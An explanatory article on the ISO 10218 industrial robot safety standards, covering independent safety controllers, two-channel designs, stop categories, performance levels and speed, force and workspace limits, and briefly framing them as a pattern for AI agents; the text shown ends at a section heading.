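# Safety-rated speed, force and workspace limits for collaborative industrial robots, and their use as a pattern for AI agents

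## What the standards cover and how they came about

ISO 10218 is the international safety standard for industrial robots. One part covers the robot and the other covers the installation around it. They include rules for keeping a robot's speed, force and position within fixed limits when people work close by. A separate part of the control system, built and certified for the purpose, monitors these limits independently of the program that directs the robot's work, and stops the robot if it exceeds one. Designers of AI agents, which are models that act through tools such as a shell or a payment service, face a related problem, and the robot standards give them an example of one approach that has been developed over a long time.

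Suppose a robot arm hands gear housings to a worker at an assembly bench, with no fence between them. The task program, which controls what the arm picks up and where it carries it, commands a speed of 800 millimetres per second on the way to the worker's hands. The firm that installed the robot has set a limit of 250 millimetres per second for that side of the bench. The safety controller has no information about the gear housings. It calculates the arm's actual speed from sensors in the joints and stops the arm if it exceeds the limit. In practice, the programmer soon lowers the commanded speed because the arm can't deliver the housings if it keeps stopping.

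An arm of this kind is a chain of rigid links connected by motor-driven joints. A mounting plate at the far end carries the tool (called the "end effector" in the standards), such as a gripper, a screwdriver or a welding torch. The tool centre point, or TCP, is a chosen reference point on the tool, such as the spot midway between a gripper's fingers, and speed and force limits usually refer to it. The elbow, halfway along the arm, can also hit someone, so some manufacturers limit it separately. The controller runs the task program and drives the motors. A person can program the arm and move it step by step with a handheld panel called the teach pendant.

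For decades, factories usually protected workers from industrial robots with a fence. The American National Standards Institute's article *ISO 10218-1:2025* traces these robots back to the Unimate, a programmable arm for which George Devol filed a patent in 1954. It handled parts of up to 500 pounds at high speed, and General Motors used it in a die-casting plant. An arm like that could not detect a person, and a new program could send it anywhere within its reach. A fence around its whole reach, with a gate switch that stopped the robot, protected everyone outside, whatever the program commanded. But the fence also kept workers away from the robot, which ruled out jobs where the robot lifts a part and a person fits it. Removing the fence requires another safeguard that works regardless of the program.

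### The documents, 2006 to 2025

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published the first edition of ISO 10218-1, for robot manufacturers, in 2006. In 2011 it revised that document and added ISO 10218-2, on building a robot into a working installation. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) gives this history in a comparison of the editions. The 2011 standard discussed people and robots working together, but industry wanted far more guidance than it contained, according to Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification* (2016). The 2026 comparison therefore goes too far in saying that the 2011 texts did not address collaborative robotics.

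The guidance came in 2016 as ISO/TS 15066, which contained the first comprehensive set of limits on force, pressure and speed for contact between robots and people. It was issued as a technical specification (TS), which ranks between a technical report and a full standard. Roberta Nelson Shea, who led the ISO group responsible and works for the robot manufacturer Universal Robots, told a conference that year that the committee had agreed on the requirements and expected to turn them into a standard, but that the document was "not quite ready for primetime", as Control Design quotes her.

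ISO published new editions of both parts in February 2025, after nearly eight years of work, according to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025). ANSI reports that Part 1 grew from 50 pages to 95 and Part 2 from 72 to 223. Much of the new text states what careful readers had already inferred. Nelson Shea (2025), in *Warning! Explicit Content*, gives lifting as an example. The 2011 edition never stated a safety factor for the loads on a moving arm, but she knows of no manufacturer that had trouble because of the omission, since a robot without such a margin would not work.

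The list of safety functions grew as well. A safety function is a single monitored limit or stop, such as a ceiling on TCP speed. Universal Robots' *Safety FAQ* reports an increase from 4 named functions to 15 in Part 1, while Nelson Shea writes of "just a few" becoming more than 20. Both figures come from the same company, so most likely one count separates variants that the other groups together.

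Most of ISO/TS 15066 went into Part 2, and the material on the robot's own capabilities went into Part 1. The specification may still continue as a separate document, since Nelson Shea expects it to become its own standard eventually.

ISO 10218 covers only robots in workplaces that exclude the public and admit only working adults (ISO, 2025, introduction to Part 1). It excludes military, medical and household robots, as well as service robots that the public can approach. Part 2 also excludes the hazards of travel when an arm is mounted on a mobile platform (ISO, 2025, page for Part 2). An arm that is acceptable under the standard beside a trained assembler is therefore not covered beside a child in a shop, even if all its limits are the same.

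### Manufacturer, integrator and user

Part 1 addresses the manufacturer and treats the robot as "partly completed machinery". An arm with no tool or task cannot yet do the work it will be bought for, and nobody can fully judge its dangers. The manufacturer is responsible for what is already there: mechanical strength, behaviour when the power fails, operating modes, stops and safety functions. Part 1 also prescribes how to measure the robot's stopping time and distance, which are needed later to decide how close a person may come before the robot must begin braking.

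The 2025 edition sorts robots into two classes. Class I is for very weak robots that pose no significant hazard on a reasonable assessment, and Part 1 allows less reliable controls for them. Almost all other robots are Class II, according to *The new standards for industrial robots*, an IBF Solutions article by ISO committee member Matthias Umbreit.

Part 2 addresses integration, the work of turning a robot into a working installation. Nelson Shea distinguishes two terms that the 2011 edition conflated. A robot application consists of the robot with its tool, its workpieces, its task program and its intended use. A robot cell is the application plus the safeguards that protect the people around it. These safeguards may be a fence, laser scanners, light curtains (beams that trigger a stop when interrupted) or the robot's own safety functions. In the risk assessment, the integrator (the firm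 that does the integration) identifies the hazards, estimates how severe and how probable the harm is, and judges whether the safeguards reduce the risk enough. The integrator also writes the handbook for the finished cell.

The task program is therefore part of the application, although it has no safety rating. A new program can move the arm past a worker's head when the old one kept it at waist height. The integrator's assessment may then no longer hold, even though the safety settings are unchanged.

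Many factories buy an arm and a gripper and put them together themselves. They may think of themselves as users, but Nelson Shea points out that Part 2 still applies to them, because its requirements cover the integration, whoever does it. ISO has no separate part for users who run a cell that someone else has built. According to ANSI, the United States has added its own Part 3, published in October 2025, on operating robot cells safely.

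### Why the standard has no "collaborative robots"

The 2025 edition avoids the term "cobot", though manufacturers still use it to sell robots, and Universal Robots counts more than 100,000 cobots of its own. ISO explains that collaboration relates to the application and not to the robot alone, so only an application can be verified and validated as collaborative.

Nelson Shea had made the case for this in 2016, using the example of a robot that handles a knife. According to Control Design's report, she said that this is not an acceptable collaborative application and that the robot needs proper guarding, even if it is so weak, or its force limits so tight, that a bump from it does no harm. Pressure is force divided by area, so a push of 50 newtons produces 5 newtons per square centimetre through a padded surface of 10 square centimetres, but 5,000 through a blade edge of one hundredth of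 a square centimetre. The arm's force limit is the same in both cases. A certificate for the arm covers that limit but cannot cover the blade, which the manufacturer has never seen.

The reverse also holds. A large, fast robot that would injure anyone it struck can still form part of a collaborative application if scanners reliably bring it to rest before a person arrives. The standards recognise several techniques for sharing space, and an installation can combine them:

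- In a monitored standstill, the robot holds still with its motors powered while the safety controller checks that it does not move, and a person may step in and work on the part.
- In hand-guided control (HGC), the operator steers the arm directly by hand.
- Speed and separation monitoring (SSM) slows or stops the robot so that it is at rest before a person can reach it.
- Power and force limiting (PFL) allows contact but keeps its force and pressure below set values.

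The 2016 specification presented these as four types of collaborative operation and called the standstill a "safety-rated monitored stop". The 2025 edition of Part 1 moves the standstill to the general safety functions and lists the other three in its clause on collaborative applications. The change makes sense because the other techniques also need a standstill, for example to keep an arm still after it has stopped for an approaching person.

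Hand-guided control had no dedicated requirements in the 2011 edition of Part 1, according to Universal Robots. Under the new edition, the operator holds a control device near the end of the arm, and the arm moves only while the operator keeps it pressed. Where constant pressing would strain the hand, a three-position switch may replace this control. The switch permits motion only in its middle position, so the arm stops if a startled operator either lets go or clenches. During hand guidance, no other source can command motion, and the arm must move smoothly. The safety controller continues to enforce speed and position limits throughout, so the operator is subject to the same kind of limits as a task program.

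### How a voluntary standard gains legal force

ISO cannot oblige anyone to follow its standards, but they gain force when countries adopt them and when laws or inspectors refer to them. A3 (2025), the automation industry's trade body, announced in September 2025 that the United States had adopted both parts as ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025. The standard is not a statute, but ANSI writes that regulators and auditors use it as a reference point during inspections. Countries adopt new editions at different times, and the Chinese equivalents in Universal Robots' list, last revised in May 2026, still date from 2011 and 2013.

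The European Union has a more formal mechanism. Its Machinery Directive, 2006/42/EC, sets essential health and safety requirements in general terms and leaves the technical detail to standards. If the European Commission cites a standard in the EU's Official Journal, the standard becomes "harmonised", and a machine built to it is presumed to meet the requirements it covers. Following the standard remains optional. CEN's *EN ISO 10218-1:2025* (2025), the European standards body's unmodified adoption of Part 1, describes itself as "one voluntary means" of conforming. A manufacturer that takes another route must show, without the presumption, that its machine meets the requirements.

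The citation of the 2025 editions took nineteen months. According to IBF Solutions, it was doubtful for some time whether they would be cited at all, because a European Court of Justice ruling had raised a copyright question. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2015* (2026) listed both parts on 7 September 2026.

The listing ends on 20 January 2027, when the Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230, replaces the Directive and the September decision repeals the Directive's list of standards. The Regulation contains the same presumption but needs its own list. According to IBF Solutions' *New Machinery Regulation*, that list was still in preparation on 21 October 2026 and was expected to be published before the end of the year. The Commission intends to carry over nearly all the standards on the old list, some with restrictions where the Regulation adds requirements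 they do not cover. One added requirement concerns protecting machines against corruption, a subject that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 also addresses in new cybersecurity clauses. If ISO 10218 were missing from the new list in January, manufacturers could still build to it but would lose the presumption.

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, in force since 27 July 2026, moves the main technical requirements for high-risk AI in machinery from the EU's AI Act to the Machinery Regulation. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) concludes that the Machinery Regulation is now the primary framework for technical compliance for AI that performs a safety function in a machine.

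Robots already in use remain subject to the edition in force at the time of sale. As of May 2026, Universal Robots held certificates to the 2011 edition for all its current models and planned to certify them to the 2025 edition by January 2027. Owners of older arms can install the new software and use the added safety functions, but this does not make the arms compliant with the 2025 edition. Factories will therefore run a mix of robots built to the old and new editions for years.

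## The safety controller and its separation from the task program

The standard controller runs the task program and drives the motors. It often shares sensors with the safety controller, and in some designs a circuit board. The separation is mainly in what each can change, since the task program cannot raise a limit or block a stop.

### One command from the program to the motors

Take the arm at the assembly bench again, with a commanded speed of 800 millimetres per second and a limit of 250. On a robot from the Swiss-Swedish manufacturer ABB, a single line of the task program orders the movement: a straight line to a named point, at a named speed, with a named tool. According to ABB's *Functional safety and SafeMove* (2025), the manual for the company's safety controller, the command then takes this route:

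1. The main computer plans the path and calculates the position that each motor should have at each moment.
2. It sends these ordered positions to the drive system and, at the same time, to the safety controller.
3. The drive system turns the motors towards the ordered positions. A sensor on each motor, called a resolver, measures the actual angle.
4. The drive system reports the measured angles to the safety controller. They travel through the main computer, but in a separate process from the ordered values.
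5. The safety controller compares the ordered positions with the measured ones. It also compares the arm's speed and position with the limits.
6. If either comparison fails, the safety controller starts a stop. At the end of the stop the contactors open, which are the switches that connect the motors to their power supply.

Comparing the commanded and measured positions detects a drive that does not follow its commands, for example because a faulty amplifier keeps turning a joint that should be still. Only the check against the limits would detect the 800 millimetres per second, because in that case the arm moves exactly as the program commanded.

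A motor always runs slightly behind its commands, so the safety controller tolerates a small lag. Work such as grinding pushes the arm further off its path, and the integrator can widen the tolerance in the area where this happens. This makes the checks there coarser, and ABB warns that people must stay out of that area.

A resolver measures the motor's angle only within one turn, but the motor turns many times during one sweep of the joint. The drive system and the safety controller therefore each count the turns. If the arm moved while the power was off, the counts may be wrong, and the safety controller allows only slow manual movement until someone moves the arm to a known position and confirms it.

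The arm must also stay up when it loses power. Hyundai Robotics' *Safety Functions* describes a circuit with two switches, either of which cuts power to both the motors and the brakes. Springs normally close a robot's brakes, and power holds them open, so cutting the power removes the driving force and clamps the joints.

The task program has very little access to the safety controller. ABB's programming language has one instruction and five functions for it. The instruction requests a check of the arm's position, and the functions read data such as checksums and the software version, but none of the six sets a limit.

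In one case, the task program does supply information the safety controller needs, which is the weight in the gripper. On ABB's collaborative arm CRB 15000, the program declares the load it has just picked up and then moves it in a straight line. The safety controller measures the joint torques during the move and accepts the declared load only if they match it. Otherwise it stops the arm and blocks automatic operation until someone has repeated the procedure by hand.

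An optional planning aid, SafeMove Assistant, reads the safety controller's active limits and plans movements at 96 percent of the permitted speed. With it, the arm at the bench would approach the worker at 240 millimetres per second without the programmer changing the programmed speed of 800. ABB states that the assistant "is not a safety function". It does not account for late path corrections, such as those for following a conveyor belt, and if it fails to slow the arm enough, the safety controller still stops the arm.

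### Two channels and the faults they catch

A safety controller can also fail. If only one processor checks the arm's speed and it freezes, the arm keeps working normally and nobody notices the failure until the arm moves too fast. Robot makers therefore build two channels that perform the same check and compare results. If the results disagree, the robot stops, because one of the channels must be faulty.

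ISO 13849-1, the general standard for safety-related controls on machines, sorts such designs into categories. Categories B and 1 have a single channel without monitoring. Category 2 has a single channel that a test device checks at intervals. In Category 3, no single fault may cause the loss of the safety function. Texas Instruments (2022), which makes processors for robot controllers, explains that the function must still work when the fault occurs and that the robot must then stay in a safe state until someone repairs it.

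Category 3 requires a single fault to be detected before the next demand only "whenever reasonably practicable", in the wording that ABB reproduces. One channel may therefore fail unnoticed. The other channel still performs the safety function, but a second fault can now disable that function. Category 4 addresses this by requiring that the function also survive an accumulation of undetected faults.

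Diagnostic coverage is the share of dangerous faults that the system's own tests detect. For example, FANUC's *Dual Check Safety Function Operator's Manual* (2012) describes an optional pulse check for its controllers' safety outputs, which are paired signals to other equipment. The check switches an output off for an instant to test whether it still can switch off. An output stuck in the "on" position appears to work in normal operation, and only a test of this kind reveals the fault. FANUC rates the outputs at Category 4 and PL e, the highest level, when the pulse check is active, but only at Category 3 and PL d when it is not.

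Two channels help little against a common-cause failure, in which one event disables both. The cause can be an overheated cabinet, a voltage surge or a programming error copied into both processors. ISO 13849-1 addresses this with a checklist that awards points for measures such as physical separation, different technologies in the two channels and overvoltage protection. A design needs at least 65 of the 100 points.

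In an invented example, each channel suffers a dangerous fault once in a million hours on average, and the robot runs continuously for 20 years, or about 175,000 hours. If nothing detects the faults, the chance that both channels have failed by the end is about 2.6 percent. That averages 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ losses of the safety function per hour, compared with 10⁻⁶ for a single channel. If tests detect 90 percent of the faults and stop the robot in time, the rate for two channels drops to about 1.7 × 10⁻⁹. But if 2 percent of all faults affect both channels at once, they add 2 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, more than ten times the rate that remained with testing. Beyond a certain point, better tests within each channel barely lower the rate, and only making the channels more independent helps.

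### How independent the designs are

Manufacturers differ in how independent they make the safety controller. Texas Instruments' *Dual external safety controllers* (2022) describes the traditional arrangement, in which two safety devices sit beside the processor that runs the robot, each with its own data, clock and power lines. Texas Instruments' *Dual integrated safety controllers* (2022) describes the other extreme, in which one safety channel sits inside the main processor and the other inside the communication processor to save board space and component cost. Each channel then shares a chip with ordinary software, so the designer must show that faults in that software cannot reach the channel.

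FANUC uses two independent processors inside the robot controller. Each checks the speed and position of the motors, and the two compare their data and calculations. Two independent channels can cut motor power, and periodic self-tests check for faults before they accumulate. The processors share a cabinet and use only the sensors already built into the motors. FANUC America's *Controls Integration* advertises this as an advantage because the customer needs no extra hardware.

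ABB's safety controller is physically part of the main computer. It has two processors that calculate in parallel, but when it compares commands with measurements, it uses the main computer's own output as one of its channels, and the measurements also pass through the main computer. It looks like the least separate of these designs. ABB compensates with checks that would expose corrupted data, such as the separate count of motor turns. Each resolver also delivers the sine and cosine of the angle as two signals. Their squares must add up to 1, so the safety controller can detect many sensor faults from the signals alone. RISE, a Swedish research institute, assessed and certified the safety functions.

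Universal Robots builds two independent safety channels that monitor each other into every robot. It distinguishes the safety controller from the standard controller that moves the arm. A safety signal can travel through a device that has other uses. For example, the teach pendant evaluates its emergency stop button and sends the result to the safety controller over a communication link with its own safety rating.

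In the FANUC and ABB designs, motion control and safety control use the same motor sensors. A sensor on the motor cannot detect that the arm beyond it is out of place, for instance after a collision has bent a part. Both channels then calculate the same wrong position, so comparing them does not reveal the error. For this reason, ABB requires each installed robot to be checked for mechanical deviations, even if ABB's safety controller supports the model. A robot's safety controller is therefore mostly independent in calculating and in cutting the power, and much less so in sensing or housing.

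### Stop categories and the safe state

The electrical standard IEC 60204-1 defines three ways to stop a machine, called stop categories. These are unrelated to the two-channel Category 3 architecture.

- A category 0 stop cuts the motor power at once. The brakes stop the arm, which leaves its programmed path as it slows.
- A category 1 stop uses the motors to brake the arm in a controlled way and cuts the power once it is still.
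- A category 2 stop also brakes under control but leaves the power on, so that the motors hold the arm in position.

Robots from Universal Robots use all three stop categories. The emergency stop button triggers a category 1 stop. The electrical standard doesn't allow category 2 for an emergency stop, because power would remain on the motors. A scanner or light curtain that detects a person usually triggers a category 2 stop, and the arm can resume work without a full restart once the person has left. If the arm exceeds a limit or the safety system finds a fault, the arm makes a category 1 or 0 stop.

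Cutting the power is not always the safest way to stop an arm, because an arm that loses power in mid-swing leaves its path and may hit something the programmer had steered around. A category 1 stop avoids this by using the motors to slow the arm along its planned path. The standard controller controls both the motors and the path, so ABB has the safety controller supervise the braking. The safety controller cuts the power immediately if the arm slows too gradually, and after one second in any case. A tilted robot or a heavy load makes this fallback more likely. ABB disables category 1 stops in one manual control mode because the arm has no planned path to follow.

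The safe state is the condition the system enters when something has gone wrong. Universal Robots' *Safety Functions Table* defines it as a stop with the drive power removed. Designers try to make faults put the system in this state without further action. In ABB's system, a signal with the value 0 switches a safety function on, so a signal line that loses power also switches it on. According to Universal Robots' *Safety Related Functions and Interfaces*, a cut wire in the emergency stop circuit triggers a category 0 stop.

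If an ABB controller loses contact with its external safety equipment, the signals from that equipment drop to 0, but the robot stops only if the integrator has linked those signals to a stop. Even a stopped robot can be dangerous, because an axis could sink under its own weight. Someone working underneath such an axis may need PL e protection, which ABB states its safety controller does not provide. In that case, the integrator has to add something like a mechanical support.

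### The force limit and the back-off

On a robot from Universal Robots, the two systems divide the work of limiting force. Suppose the arm presses a worker's hand against the bench. The safety function continuously calculates how much torque each joint may produce without exceeding the force limit at the tool or the elbow, and the joints keep their torque within that range. If the force exceeds the limit anyway, the safety function stops the robot. The safety controller has a fixed time before it must start the stop, and the stated response time includes it.

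The arm then moves back slightly, to where it was before the force exceeded the limit, which takes the pressure off the worker's hand. The standard controller performs this "back-off", and Universal Robots states that it is not part of the safety function, though a worker would probably assume it is. The reliability figures for the force limit cover only the stop.

An integrator can therefore count on the arm to stop, but has to plan for it to stay there with the worker's hand still underneath. The risk assessment has to cover whether the worker could bear the remaining force and how someone would free the hand. The remaining force may exceed the limit. ABB warns that, with its force function, contact force keeps rising after the stop begins because the arm needs some distance to come to rest.

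The stop is safety-rated and the retreat is not, because a stop is simple enough to test thoroughly and is the right response to almost any fault. A retreat is a new movement that needs a direction and a clear path, and it could press the arm against somebody on the other side. Certifying it would mean showing that it is safe in all those situations. It is still useful as an unrated extra, since the arm remains at rest if the retreat fails.

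### How often a safety function may fail

In these standards, a dangerous failure is one that leaves a safety function unable to act when needed. A fault that stops the robot for no reason does not count as dangerous. The PFH is the average number of dangerous failures per hour, and ISO 13849-1 assigns a range of PFH values to each performance level. The last column below applies these ranges to a fleet of 100,000 robots that each run 4,000 hours a year, roughly two shifts a day.

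| Performance level | PFH | Average time between dangerous failures | Failures per year in the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 to 100,000 hours | 4,000 to 40,000 |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 100,000 to 333,000 hours | 1,200 to 4,000 |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 333,000 to 1 million hours | 400 to 1,200 |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 1 to 10 million hours | 40 to 400 |
| e | below 10⁻⁷ | over 10 million hours | below 40 |

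Universal Robots states a PFH below 1.8 × 10⁻⁷ for each of its safety functions, or less than one dangerous failure in about 5.6 million hours. The fleet in the table is about as large as the company's own sales and would run 400 million hours a year. Over those hours, the bound would allow up to 72 dangerous failures of any one function.

A failure in this figure means that one robot has lost one safety function. For that to injure someone, the arm must also do something the function should have prevented, while a person is within reach and before anyone notices the fault. The figure is an upper limit. Universal Robots explains that it updated its values to allow itself more choice of components when supplies run short, so some robots may do considerably better. Multiplying the 72 by the number of safety functions would give the wrong total, because the functions share hardware and one fault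 is likely to disable several of them together.

Engineers calculate the probability of dangerous failure per hour (PFH) from component failure rates, the category, the diagnostic coverage and an allowance for common-cause failures, not from accident counts. The PFH covers random hardware faults. Programming errors do not occur at a random rate, so the standards address them through rules for how manufacturers develop and test safety software.

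Part 2 of ISO 10218 sets default performance levels (PL) for the functions of a finished installation. IBF Solutions lists PL d for the protective stop, which a scanner or light curtain triggers, and for the reduced speed of at most 250 millimetres per second. The emergency stop needs only PL c because it works only if someone presses the button in time, so nobody should rely on it as the main protection. Integrators may depart from the defaults if they document a fuller risk assessment. Manufacturers can also exceed them. FANUC, for example, rates its emergency stop at PL e and its position and speed checks at PL d.

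A protective stop usually depends on several devices. A laser scanner detects the person, a logic unit evaluates the signal, and the robot stops. If any of them fails, the whole function fails, so their PFH values add up. With a scanner at 0.8 × 10⁻⁷, a logic unit at 0.1 × 10⁻⁷ and a robot at 1.8 × 10⁻⁷, the sum is 2.7 × 10⁻⁷, well within PL d. With a cheaper scanner at 8.5 × 10⁻⁷, the sum is 10.4 × 10⁻⁷. The chain then reaches only PL c and does not meet the default for a protective stop, even though every part meets at least PL d by itself.

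The integrator needs the PFH values for this sum. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the 2025 edition requires robot manufacturers to state them for every safety function, along with the performance level, diagnostic coverage and response time. If the PFH values are unknown, ISO 13849-1 offers a cruder method based on the lowest performance level in the chain and the number of parts that have it. Up to three PL d parts in series still count as PL d, but a fourth lowers the result to PL c.

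The 2011 edition required PL d with Category 3, or an equivalent under a related standard. The 2025 edition also lets a robot meet the requirement without Category 3's double structure if its PFH is below 4.43 × 10⁻⁷. Ferraro, Freda and Pera (2025), researchers at Inail, the Italian institute for insurance against accidents at work, conclude in *New standards for industrial robots* that a Category 2 design can now qualify. Markus Winter, a product manager at the robot-control maker KEBA, asked in an interview on the draft whether single-channel safety would come to robotics (*The new robotics standard ISO 10218*, 2024).

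The two requirements protect against different errors. A Category 3 system keeps its safety function after any single fault, including one that nobody thought likely. A PFH is only as accurate as the failure rates used to calculate it, and in a single channel with periodic tests, a fault can disable the safety function until the next test. A single-channel robot has fewer parts and costs less, but Universal Robots intends to keep two channels under the new edition.

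### Class I and Class II

The 2025 edition no longer requires PL d for the weakest robots, which it places in Class I. A Class I robot must have moving parts that weigh at most 10 kilograms, a tool centre point that can move at no more than 250 millimetres per second, and a maximum force of no more than 50 newtons. Ferraro and colleagues stress that these values refer to what the arm can physically do. A fast robot whose safety controller limits it to 250 millimetres per second remains in Class II, because it could exceed that speed if the controller failed.

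Class II robots need PL d for their safety functions, while Class I robots need only PL b, which a single channel without monitoring can achieve. At the weakest level PL b allows, a function fails dangerously once in 100,000 hours, or once in 25 years of two-shift work. This is considered enough for Class I robots because such a failure can do little harm. Their force limit of 50 newtons is below the level at which people in a German study began to feel pain, on every part of the body tested.

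Ferraro and colleagues see a difficulty for integrators, who may fit a dangerous tool to such an arm. A high-risk application can require PL c or PL d, but if its protective stop combines a PL b robot stop with a PL c tool stop, the whole function reaches PL b at most. The robot's structure determines how far the manufacturer can improve it. A Category B design stays at PL b, Category 1 can reach PL c with better components, and anything higher requires tests or a second channel. The integrator can also add an external safety function with a higher PL. These measures cost money, so a Class II robot may be cheaper for a high-risk application.

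### What a rating leaves open

A performance level measures how reliably the safety controller enforces a limit, not whether the limit is right. If an integrator enters 2,500 millimetres per second instead of 250, a PL d controller enforces the wrong limit just as reliably. ABB therefore warns that nobody may rely on a configuration for personal safety until someone has validated it on the actual robot.

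The safety rating also covers only the robot itself. Universal Robots' safety system does not monitor whether the gripper or its cable works, so a gripper can drop a heavy part on someone's foot while every safety function operates correctly.

Changing a robot's tool can make a correct speed limit wrong. Suppose the tool centre point is 100 millimetres from the axis of a wrist joint. A technician fits a longer gripper, whose tip is 250 millimetres from the axis, but doesn't update the safety settings. When only the wrist turns, the safety controller still limits the old point to 250 millimetres per second, so the new tip can reach 625 millimetres per second. Both channels compute the same result, neither has a fault, and the PFH is unchanged.

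## Limits on position, speed and stopping distance

A safety controller can enforce many limits using only the motor sensors, without data on where people are. Safeguards that respond to people, or to contact with them, build on these limits. DGUV, the umbrella organisation of Germany's statutory accident insurers, explains that a robot with a force limit normally needs a speed limit too, because the safety system takes time to react to a contact.

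### The four spaces

ISO 10218 uses different terms for the space the arm could reach and the space it may use.

- The maximum space is everything the arm can sweep through, including its tool and workpiece, if nothing restricts it.
- The restricted space is the part of the maximum space that the arm cannot leave, because mechanical stops or safety functions limit its movement.
- The operating space is the part of the restricted space that the arm actually uses when it runs its task program.
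- The protected space is the area that a fence, scanner or other safeguard guards. The 2011 edition called it the "safeguarded space", as Hartmann and colleagues note.

Suppose an arm with its gripper reaches 1.2 metres in every direction. The integrator sets a boundary half a metre in front of the base, on the worker's side, and fences the other three sides. The task program moves the arm only between a parts rack and the bench. A programmer can enlarge the operating space by adding a second rack, but only up to the edge of the restricted space. If the arm starts braking at the boundary and needs 0.25 metres to stop, the restricted space extends 0.25 metres beyond the boundary.

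### What each limit monitors

The table lists the limits on Universal Robots arms, with the tolerances the company publishes.

| Limit | Monitored quantity | Typical use | Tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint position | Angle of each joint | Keeping the arm from swinging towards an aisle | None listed |
| Joint speed | Turning speed of each joint | Preventing sudden fast turns | 1.15° per second |
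| Safety plane | Position of the tool and elbow | Keeping the tool out of a worker's area | 40 mm |
| Tool orientation | Angle between the tool and a set direction | Keeping a torch pointed away from people | 3° |
| Speed | Speed of the tool and elbow | Limiting how far the arm moves before someone can react | 50 mm/s |
| Stopping time | Time the arm would need to stop | Keeping stops as short as the risk assessment assumes | 50 ms |
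| Stopping distance | Distance the arm would need to stop | The same, for distance | 40 mm |

Manufacturers differ in when the arm responds. ABB arms start to stop only after they exceed a limit. For most limits, the integrator can choose a category 0 stop, a controlled category 1 stop, or only an output signal, in which case the arm keeps moving. Epson's *Explanation of Robot Controller Safety Functions* also describes an emergency stop after the arm has exceeded its limit. Epson includes limits on joint position as standard but charges extra for the speed and position limits that apply in automatic operation, so an integrator cannot assume every arm has them.

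Universal Robots arms slow down before they reach a limit and stop if slowing is not enough. At the assembly bench, where the program commands 800 millimetres per second and the limit is 250, an ABB arm without its planning aid would stop, while a Universal Robots arm would keep delivering gear housings more slowly.

A joint limit restricts a joint's angle, regardless of where the tool is. ABB's manual shows an example in which the safety controller stops an arm because one joint is outside its range, even though the tool appears to be in a safe place. A plane restricts where the arm can be in the room, so it is easier to match to a bench or a walkway. ABB also allows closed zones, and the integrator chooses whether the robot must stay inside or outside each one.

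Joint speed needs its own limit because a joint can turn quickly while the tool moves slowly. A tool speed of 250 millimetres per second corresponds to a joint speed of about 14 degrees per second when the tool is 1 metre from the joint's axis, and about 72 degrees per second when it is 0.2 metres away. A singularity is a posture in which the arm loses one direction of movement, for example because two joint axes line up. Near a singularity, even a slow straight movement of the tool may require one joint to spin very quickly.

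The speed limit applies to the elbow as well as the tool. No rigid section of the arm can move faster than its ends, so Universal Robots considers this equivalent to monitoring the whole arm. But the wrist joints lie between the elbow and the tool, and the wrist can move faster than both if the forearm swings forward while the tool swings back. Universal Robots also limits the speed of the tool flange, the plate that carries the tool. ABB monitors the wrist centre only in manual mode. In automatic mode, its path planning does not account for elbow speed, so the elbow can trigger a stop even if the programmed tool speed is within the limit.

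In a monitored standstill, the permitted speed is zero. If a joint on an ABB robot starts to move, the safety controller triggers a category 0 stop. The arm may still jerk slightly because detecting the movement takes time. The check protects a person in the robot's workspace only if it covers every axis, including any track or turntable that moves with the robot.

### Why a position limit also limits speed

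Suppose an arm moves straight towards a safety plane at 1.0 metre per second. The safety controller takes 0.1 seconds to react, and the arm then brakes at 3.33 metres per second squared. The arm travels 0.10 metres during the reaction time and 0.15 metres while braking. If the reaction begins only when the tool crosses the plane, the tool stops 0.25 metres past it.

To stay on the right side, the arm must always be slow enough to stop in the distance it has left. With speed v, reaction time T, deceleration a and remaining distance d, the highest permitted speed satisfies

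vT + v²/(2a) = d

Solving for v gives

v = √((aT)² + 2ad) − aT

For this arm, the formula gives a maximum speed of 1.0 metre per second at 0.25 metres from the plane, about 0.55 at 0.10 metres and 0.09 at 0.01 metres. A plane therefore acts as a speed limit that tightens as the tool approaches. The limit applies only to speed towards the plane, so an arm moving parallel to it could go faster.

When the arm is close to the plane, better brakes help less than a faster reaction. At 0.10 metres, halving the reaction time or doubling the deceleration would each raise the permitted speed to 0.67 metres per second. At 0.01 metres, halving the reaction time would raise it from 0.09 to 0.14 metres per second, while doubling the deceleration would barely change it. This close to the plane, the arm covers most of the remaining distance before it begins to brake.

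The formula assumes constant braking, but a real arm's braking distance also depends on its load and posture. Universal Robots' *Configurable Safety Functions* says that the robot's planes, joint position limits and tool orientation limits all allow for the expected stopping distance. ABB leaves this allowance to the integrator and warns that a position limit may need extra room behind it for the arm to stop. For the arm in the example, the integrator would have to put the plane 0.25 metres in front of anything the tool must not reach.

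An integrator can recover some of that strip with a slow zone, since ABB allows a separate speed limit for each zone. At 0.25 metres per second, the example arm stops within about 0.034 metres, so the integrator could put the plane that far from the worker's area and add a slow zone 0.22 metres deep in front of it. If the arm entered the slow zone at 1.0 metre per second, it would violate the speed limit at once and stop 0.25 metres later, just short of the worker's area. This works only if another limit keeps the arm from exceeding 1.0 metre per second.

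### Limits on the stop itself

The stopping-distance limit applies throughout the workspace because a person may stand anywhere along the arm's path, and a plane protects only one place. The safety controller continuously estimates how far the arm would travel if it stopped now and lowers the speed if that distance is getting too long. If the integrator sets a limit of 0.15 metres, the example arm may move at up to 0.72 metres per second. With a heavy part that reduces its deceleration to 2.0 metres per second squared, it may move at only 0.60 metres per second. A fixed speed limit would have to be set for the heaviest part and would slow the arm even when the gripper is empty.

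The stopping-time limit works the same way. The example arm takes 0.1 seconds to react plus v/a seconds to brake, so a limit of 0.3 seconds permits speeds of up to 0.67 metres per second.

The 2025 edition of ISO 10218-1 added both functions. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the annex on measuring stopping time and distance now applies only to robots without these functions. For those robots, the manufacturer must provide data at 33, 66 and 100 percent of speed, load and extension, which makes 27 combinations if it tests them all. Universal Robots says that users of the two functions need not check the robot's stopping performance periodically, because the safety controller monitors it continuously.

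### Tolerances and where to put a plane

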